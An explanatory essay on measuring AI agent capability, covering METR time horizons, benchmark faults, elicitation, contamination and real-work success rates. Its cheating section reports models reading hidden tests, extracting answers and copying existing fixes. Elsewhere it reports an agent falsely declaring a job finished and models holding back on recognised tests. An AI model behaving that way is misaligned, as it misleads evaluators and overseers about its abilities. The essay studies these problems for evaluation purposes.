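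A time horizon is therefore based on how long tasks take a capable newcomer. Suppose the engineer who looks after a company's order database could migrate it in four hours. A contractor would first have to learn how the systems fit together and find the nightly billing program, and might need 20 to 72 hours if the same ratios held. To judge whether an agent could manage the migration, the company should compare the agent's horizon with the contractor's time, because using the engineer's four hours would make the estimate far too optimistic.

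Leaving out failed attempts biases the times in the other direction. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Suppose four people try a task. If one finishes in four hours, another finishes in five, and the other two give up after eight, the recorded length is about four and a half hours. Longer recorded times would have given the agents that complete such tasks longer horizons.

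The agents' failures, however, do count toward their horizons. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model matches people on five-hour tasks. By Ord's analysis, people's horizon on these tasks was about an hour and a half, shorter than Opus 4.5's. This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was a better engineer than the baseliners, some of whom may have stopped because they had other things to do.

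In the formula, success depends only on the ratio *t*/*h*, so if every human time were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the growth from one model to the next would look the same. But if only the times for long tasks were too high, the newest models' horizons would be overestimated the most, and growth would look faster than it was. Errors in the times for long tasks therefore matter most for a forecast, and METR has timed those tasks the least.

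### Outgrowing the tasks

A suite can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks and completes others. If a model succeeded in every run, raising *h* would always make the observed results more probable, so the best estimate would be infinite. METR had a milder form of this problem in 2026. It noted in February that most tasks in its original suite took contractors eight hours or less, while the best models were already completing many of the longest ones.

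In January 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring programs had errors, or agents could easily get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched the software it used to run the tests from Vivaria to Inspect, which AISI developed.

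| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

GPT-4's measured horizon fell by about a third and GPT-5's rose by more than half, although none of these models had changed. The shifts came mainly from different tasks and new runs. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, the estimated growth between them was also faster. Anyone who compares horizons from two versions of the suite could mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the models.

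The software change mattered less on average, but not for every model. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR switched to Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The drop in average score was statistically significant for o3 and GPT-4o, so something in the older scaffold or its prompts probably suited them better.

The larger suite narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, compared with 6 of 14 in the first suite. The other 26 had estimated times, which the bootstrap treats as exact, so some of the added precision is not real.

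In March 2026 METR also corrected its statistical analysis, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The change is small compared with the intervals, but it matters to anyone who combined values from before and after the correction.

The suite soon had too few long tasks again. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of its hardest tasks, which is why the interval on its estimate was so wide. Lee reports that METR's David Rein warned, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. If a model completed three out of five such tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, so one could hardly distinguish a ten-hour horizon from a fifty-hour one with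 these data. METR described the result as the most it could measure without new tasks. The next model to cause problems, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so by cheating.

Other measures based on human time have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks done without written reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The post lists longer tasks among the things its suite lacks.

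Building longer tasks is slow and expensive. About four people usually attempt each of METR's tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. At that rate, 30 new tasks of 40 hours each would require 4,800 hours of skilled work, nearly twice what METR needed for its whole first suite, and many of the attempts would fail. In early 2026, a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents until the end of the year. Agents had already produced imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take people weeks or months to build.

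*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to avoid new timing studies. It estimates task difficulty from many models' results, calibrates this scale against tasks with known human times, and then predicts human times for tasks that no person has attempted. This would make new benchmarks easier to add. But a prediction of 40 hours would mean only that the task is as hard for models as a 40-hour task is expected to be. It couldn't provide independent evidence that a model had completed a week's work, and the calibration would be weakest for very long tasks because few of them have known human times.

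METR published the next version of its suite on 20 November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes tasks with far longer estimated human times. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week means 40 hours, this is two and a half times the minimum that METR gave for Mythos Preview in the spring. The figure is second-hand and rounded, so it should not be compared closely with values from the older suites. The new tasks allow the suite to measure longer horizons, but any errors in the estimated human times carry over into those measurements.

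### Objections to the measure

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to both the tasks and the people timed on them. Citing METR's own paper, he says that a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few limit the agent's resources or penalize its mistakes. The database migration, by contrast, involves other people, a tight time limit and mistakes that can't be undone. Naam adds that requiring automatic scoring selects for clear-cut work.

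METR doesn't dispute any of this. Kwa and colleagues wrote that such differences cast doubt on whether the rapid gains on their tasks would carry over to real work, and METR has since added more open-ended tasks. The disagreement is about what the benchmark shows despite these differences. Witkin thinks it provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace a large share of knowledge workers, and that it is hard to say what else of substance it shows. The first claim is defensible, but the second goes too far, because the horizons show that models went from a few minutes to several hours of well-specified software work in under three years. That would help the company decide which parts of the migration to hand over.

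Witkin also calls the baseliners an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. Kwa and colleagues report that these people had about five years of relevant experience on average and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The baseliners made 286 successful attempts at about 82 of the longer tasks, roughly three and a half per task. If skilled people's times typically differ by a factor of two, the average of three or four attempts could easily be wrong by 40% or 50%. Random errors of this size largely cancel out over a whole suite, but a bias does not, and more attempts by the same kind of people would not remove it. The bias could go in either direction. Unusually able baseliners would make the tasks look short and the horizons too low, whereas people who lack context make the tasks look long, as the contractors did. A bias in either direction leaves the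 growth rate unchanged if it affects all tasks equally.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more basic complaint. He praises the care that went into the tasks, such as one on matching payments across currencies and time zones, which has a recorded human time of 23 hours 37 minutes. But he rejects the chart's use of human time as a measure of difficulty and a 50% success rate as a measure of ability.

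It's easy to find tasks for which human time is a bad guide. Ord, who is much more sympathetic to METR's method, mentions simple puzzles about space and physics that people solve quickly but AI finds hard, and other tasks that would take people extremely long but that AI does quickly. No single horizon could describe a model across such a mixture, and METR says that a horizon is always specific to a kind of task and a group of people.

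The relationship is much stronger within METR's own suite, where human time explains about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rates, according to Kwa and colleagues. They noticed one exception: success rates change suddenly between the single-step tasks, which take under a minute, and the longer ones. The two groups come from different sets of tasks, so the change may reflect the kind of task more than its length.

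Nguyen and Fithian found a larger exception. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible function *f*, which can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × *f*(log₂ *t*).

Here α is the ability of the model, while β and *f* are the same for all models. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. It was close to straight for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly any harder for models than two-minute ones. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger one.

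The rise in METR's time horizons from GPT-4's four minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour crosses the flat stretch, so it probably represents less progress than the same proportional rise would among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they recommend publishing the relationship between time and difficulty alongside the horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. A second flat stretch, for example at 20 to 60 hours, would make the next generation seem to have improved much more than it had.

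The 50% mark has a good statistical basis, because a limited number of runs gives the most precise estimate of length at the middle of the curve, as the seven-second result for Opus 4.5 illustrates. It is still a poor standard for most purposes. A company wouldn't give its orders to an agent that loses half of them, and even at 80% the horizon of Opus 4.5 was under half an hour. The choice of mark matters a great deal in deciding what to let an agent do, but it made little difference to the trend Kwa and colleagues measured, because the 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon.

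None of these objections concerns planning, but the measure has a limitation there too. A horizon combines choosing, executing and revising in one number, so it can rise without any improvement in planning. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
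| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often repeated a failed action and o1 almost never did, so this part of the gain came from changing course after a failure. Poor planning accounted for at least as large a share of o1's failures as of GPT-4's. Planning may still have improved, since o1 completed many of the easier tasks and its failures came from harder ones, where a good plan is more difficult to find. METR would have needed to compare the two models' plans on the same tasks to learn whether planning had improved.

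## Checking whether a score is too low or too high

METR calculates a time horizon from successes and failures, and some of these can mislead. A model may fail because its scaffold deleted its notes or because the scoring program rejected a correct answer. It may succeed because it found the answer in a file that the designers forgot to remove. Evaluators therefore check the runs before they trust the score:

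| What to check | Sign of a fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | An older model scores below its published result | Too low |
| Scaffold | The agent forgets what it has learned, or addresses a user who isn't there | Too low |
| Token budget | Many runs end at the limit, and the score is still rising there | Too low |
| Attempts | The model passes and fails the same task in different runs | Too low, if one success is enough |
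| Tasks that models never pass | Working solutions fail on details missing from the instructions | Too low |
| Successful runs | The agent read the hidden tests or found the published answer | Too high |
| Memory of the tasks | The model knows details of the solution that the task doesn't contain | Too high |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research group, checked its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published numbers for GPT-5.4 before relying on its own results (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

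METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes spurious failures there. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, which is kept separate so that prompts aren't fitted to the test tasks. Programs and staff then flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which to re-score. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, scaffold, budget or extra training, and it can change a score a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) surveys results on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software for models to repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Newer models may need less help, but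 high scores also leave less room for differences. An evaluator who tested the old model in the weaker scaffold and the new one in a good scaffold would overstate the progress between them by up to 20 points.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR underestimates current models because it doesn't run them in Claude Code or Codex, the coding scaffolds made by Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) compared these scaffolds with its more general defaults, ReAct and Triframe, using one model for each comparison. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Triframe generates several possible actions before each step and has the model rate them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples for Opus 4.5, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

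The transcripts suggest some reasons. Developers built Claude Code and Codex for users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher also read the runs where the commercial scaffolds did unusually badly, and re-scored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks.

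METR acknowledges that its versions of the two scaffolds were still rough. Results from two models also can't settle the question for later ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better in Codex CLI on ExeWorldBench's long tasks. Testing more tasks won't necessarily help, because a scaffold that suits a model badly will hold it back on the new tasks too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change an evaluation's conclusions, and that combining different benchmarks can give a more reliable ranking at lower cost.

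The effect of a small prompt change can be easy to misread. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested whether coding agents do better when told their token limit. Agents given a sentence with no useful content solved 7.2 percentage points more tasks than agents given nothing, and telling agents the limit did no better than that sentence. An evaluator who compared the budget message only with no message would have attributed the gain to the budget information. Evaluators should therefore check that a new prompt beats a meaningless one of similar length.

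In the same experiment, the limit itself lowered the score by 20 points, although it cut the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold. But an agent that often reaches its limit doesn't always need a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on a set of cybersecurity challenges, yet a much larger simulated token budget barely improved its results. The model was probably using its tokens without getting closer to a solution. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) removed a 5-million-token limit, and some agents improved substantially while others didn't. More tokens couldn't have helped one agent, which treated a workload of millions of items as if it contained 49, answered those and reported the job finished with nearly all its token budget left.

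Repeated attempts show whether a model fails at random or keeps failing the same tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of its tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI figures in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. If every task had the same 55.9% chance, four independent attempts would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96%. Most of Sol's failures must therefore come from tasks that it fails almost every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so nearly all of its failures were on tasks that it could sometimes solve.

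METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that models often recognise tests and may hold back on them. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks the ability, even if better scaffolds, more tokens and more attempts all fail to raise it.

### One model, two harnesses

The largest recent effect of this kind comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

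The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, a feature called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

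| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At every setting, the run with the lower score also cost more. This is a good sign of weak elicitation, because the extra cost suggests that the model was repeatedly redoing work. The two headline figures come from different settings. At maximum effort, the scores to compare are 62.7% and 98.6%.

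OpenAI had already described the cause in July 2026, after investigating a poor score by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff read the attempts and saw the model dwell on each move without making much progress. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces this to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

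Whether the higher figure is the right one depends on the question. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a truly general AI should cope with it. OpenAI recommends the settings its customers use. The Provider Adapter gives the better estimate of what Astra can do, since it is hardly unfair to let a model remember its own reasoning. Measuring a trend across generations requires the same harness throughout, but the results can still mislead if developers increasingly train models to rely on features the harness lacks.

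Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opened with the 99.9% figure alone. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this error in correcting its own coverage. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

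### Faulty tasks

A scoring program can reject good work every time, and then no amount of elicitation will help. In early 2026, OpenAI noticed that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Experts had already selected the benchmark's 500 problems from 1,699 to remove faulty ones. For each problem, a model receives a bug description and the project's code, and its fix must pass hidden tests.

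OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair that used another name failed.
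- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests checked repairs to three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages are of the problems that o3 found difficult, not of the whole benchmark, and amount to 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%). If no model could pass any of those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. A forecaster could easily have mistaken this ceiling for a slowdown in AI progress.

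A model can also fail a sound task every time. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators can use repeated failures to choose which tasks to inspect, but they can only find out whether a task is broken by inspecting it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

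The second audit also looked for lenient tests, which pass incomplete repairs and make scores too high. The first audit was unlikely to find them because it examined only problems that a model had often failed. The agents found lenient tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4%.

Lenient tests don't fully explain the scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the agents' review left only 531 sound tasks and the engineers' review left 482. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents considered broken, or 105 that the engineers did. Lenient tests could account for about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. In the other cases, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer, or the reviewers may have been too strict. A score higher than the share of sound tasks is a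 reason to look closely at the successes.

### Cheating

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in ReAct. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

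| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. Such a run doesn't show that the model can do the task, but the model might have been able to do it without cheating, so this rule can make the measured horizon too short.

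Counting cheating as success makes little sense for a time horizon, because the human time is how long a person needs to do the intended work. If a person would need 20 hours to write a program, a model that copies the hidden answer hasn't done 20 hours' worth of work. Counting it does make sense if the evaluator wants to know what a model can achieve by any means.

Discarding the runs treats them as no evidence either way. This is fair if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't, but it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR without any data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

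METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That may well be right, but a forecaster can't then use the conclusion as evidence that the trend continued.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the test again. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). The model had passed 87.1% of the tasks, but in 63% of its successes it had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell to 73.0%. Counting the retrieved answers as failures would have given 32%, far below the new score. Discarding those tasks would have given 71%, which is close to the new score, although that may be luck. The model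 could evidently solve about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had looked up, unless it also remembered some of the fixes.

Cheating also distorts comparisons, because some models do it much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that rates on CheatBench, a benchmark from CAIS, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the rates were 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Opus 5.5's rate differed between the two tests, so a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model. CAIS's Mantas Mazeika says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating.

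Evaluators can look for loopholes in a benchmark before they test any model. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### Tasks in the training data

A model may also have seen the answers before the test, which is called contamination. This is likely whenever designers take tasks from public sources, because developers train models on the same material. Replacing the names in a planning puzzle with random strings removes some of the benefit, but this method doesn't suit software repair tasks, which depend on the real names in the code.

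OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and the software version that introduced it. A test with unstated requirements therefore gives a model that remembers the answer an advantage over one that works only from the description.

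To look for more cases, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its solution and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail they revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced parts of some original repairs. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recalled the exact change and its line numbers.

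Asking a model to recite a task can prove that the model has seen it, but can't prove that it hasn't, since a model may use knowledge that it fails to recite. The probe also doesn't show how many points the exposure added. To measure that, evaluators would have to compare scores on the old tasks with scores on new, unpublished ones of similar difficulty.

OpenAI recommends writing tasks privately and putting passwords on any that have to be shared. Designers can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to find the tasks and remove them from their training data. The string works only if developers filter for it and other people don't post the solutions without it.

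### Reporting the result

A score should be reported with enough detail for readers to see which of these faults could affect it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model stepped in. Readers can use these counts to check how much the exclusion matters. If Fable averaged about 60%, perfect scores on the missing nine would have added only about three points, too few to close the gap.

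For a time horizon, the report line should give the score, the interval, the scaffold, the budget, the treatment of cheating and the known faults in the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's published results and methods give:

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 5 h 20 min (95% interval 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) on Time Horizon 1.1. This was measured with the ReAct scaffold, and using Claude Code instead made no significant difference. The budget was 8 million tokens, and raising it to 32 million in Claude Code barely changed the result. Cheating counts as failure. The figure has two known faults. The human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates, and the figure predates a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

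## How test scores compare with real work

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes comes from METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a way to score the result. Much of the company's migration has neither. Somebody has to ask the finance department whether invoices may go out a day late, work out which of two badly documented billing programs is still in use, and decide whether the new setup will be easy to maintain. An agent could do very well on METR's tasks without ever having done this kind of work.

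Automatic scoring favours clear-cut work. It also restricts the form of a solution and reduces the need for value judgments, as METR acknowledges in a passage that Witkin quotes. The goals of workplace tasks can change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. These tasks are also connected, as Lee notes, so a flaw that does not lower a test score can cause trouble in the next task.

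Training probably widens the gap between test scores and real work, because reinforcement learning improves models most on the kind of work that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Results that take a long time to appear are especially hard to train on or test. For example, a bad database design might cause no trouble until next year's Christmas sales, which is too late for a training run or a test to detect it.

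### When people judge the result

METR studied part of this gap in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Algorithmic scoring runs a set of tests on the agent's code, while holistic scoring has a person read the work and decide whether it is good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but none of it was ready to add to the project as it stood. The problems included too few tests, poor documentation, poor formatting and other weaknesses in code quality. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task.

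Zero successes in 18 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 18%, and the model dates from early 2025. The estimate of repair time is more useful than the zero because it shows that the agent saved a developer some work, even though the developer couldn't use the code as it was. For a company that plans to review everything anyway, repair time matters more than either score.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that consist mainly of judgment. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be fairly low if a model can reach it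 without producing anything that METR's staff would use.

Ratings like these are hard to turn into a trend. They rank models, but they don't show whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than the step from there to a useful evaluation. An expert also has to spend time rating each new design, and another expert might rate it differently. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

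### What happened to the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated

Developers have another source of evidence, because their own staff give agents thousands of real tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

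OpenAI had described its method in September, in a first report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classifies each session, looking for evidence of whether the task succeeded and estimating how long a person would have needed. OpenAI then groups the tasks by estimated length and calculates each group's success rate. The September charts leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

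Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes can change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose that 30 of 100 sessions are uncertain and that 32 of the other 70 succeeded. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain sessions failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. A researcher who gives up on an agent and does the job by hand may leave no clear record of failure, in which case the reported rate is too high.

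The task lengths are also uncertain, because nobody timed a person on these tasks. If the classifier reads the whole session before it estimates the length, it could overestimate the length of tasks the agent struggled with for a long time. Failures would then end up in the longer groups and make the agents look worse on long tasks.

In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention by a person. The November figures are for agents working alone, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

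Success varied even more by kind of work than by length. OpenAI gives the rates for monitoring, launching and inference code, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds the other two:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
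| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models (inference) | 25% |

Agents did worst at inference code, even though a program can test whether it is fast and gives the right output. They did much better at answering questions, which is harder to score automatically, so ease of checking doesn't explain this order. Task length may explain some of the difference, if monitoring tasks tend to be short, and so may the number of other systems the code has to work with. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a similar pattern across broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

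These figures contain little evidence about choosing a long plan. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. The company also asked researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Those who worked on its later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some who worked on its initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. So in most cases, a person had probably decided what to do before the agent began.

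### When people change what they delegate

METR tests successive models on the same tasks until it revises the suite. OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever work they need done at the time, and OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from changes in what the researchers delegate.

The effect can be large. Take an agent that never improves and always succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference code. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks, the overall success rate is

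0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%.

If monitoring grows to 40% of the tasks, the success rate rises to 47%, even though the agent is no better at any of them. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In January, researchers used agents mostly for research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using agents notably more for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. Sorting tasks by length reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the mix can also change among the two-to-four-hour tasks.

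People may also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports on Codex use inside and outside OpenAI. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Even tasks of the same length can become harder if researchers stop choosing only the tidy ones. The two effects work against each other, and the published rates don't show which is stronger.

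A company can correct for changes in the mix by keeping the weights fixed. If *wᵢ* is the share of tasks of kind *i* in March and *pᵢ* is the October success rate for that kind, the adjusted October rate is

Σ *wᵢ pᵢ*.

This removes the effect of more monitoring, but not of changes in task difficulty within each kind. OpenAI could deal with that by saving a sample of March's tasks, with copies of the files and systems as they were, and giving them to each new model. This private benchmark of real work would also slowly go out of date as the work changed.

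Benchmarks have a similar problem when designers add tasks, as METR did in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) concludes that it is important to define which population of tasks a suite should represent. OpenAI's data come from a clear population, the tasks its researchers delegate, but that population keeps changing.

### Are real-work horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses internal data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The corresponding benchmark estimates are nearly nine hours (33 times as long) and about six hours (41 times as long).

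Naam's own figure of 16 minutes is longer than the one OpenAI reports because he adjusted for the ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers sometimes give agents, and for occasional failures of the agents' tools. The adjustment is reasonable, because if one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Google's nine-minute figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. According to Naam, the chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the figure is growing.

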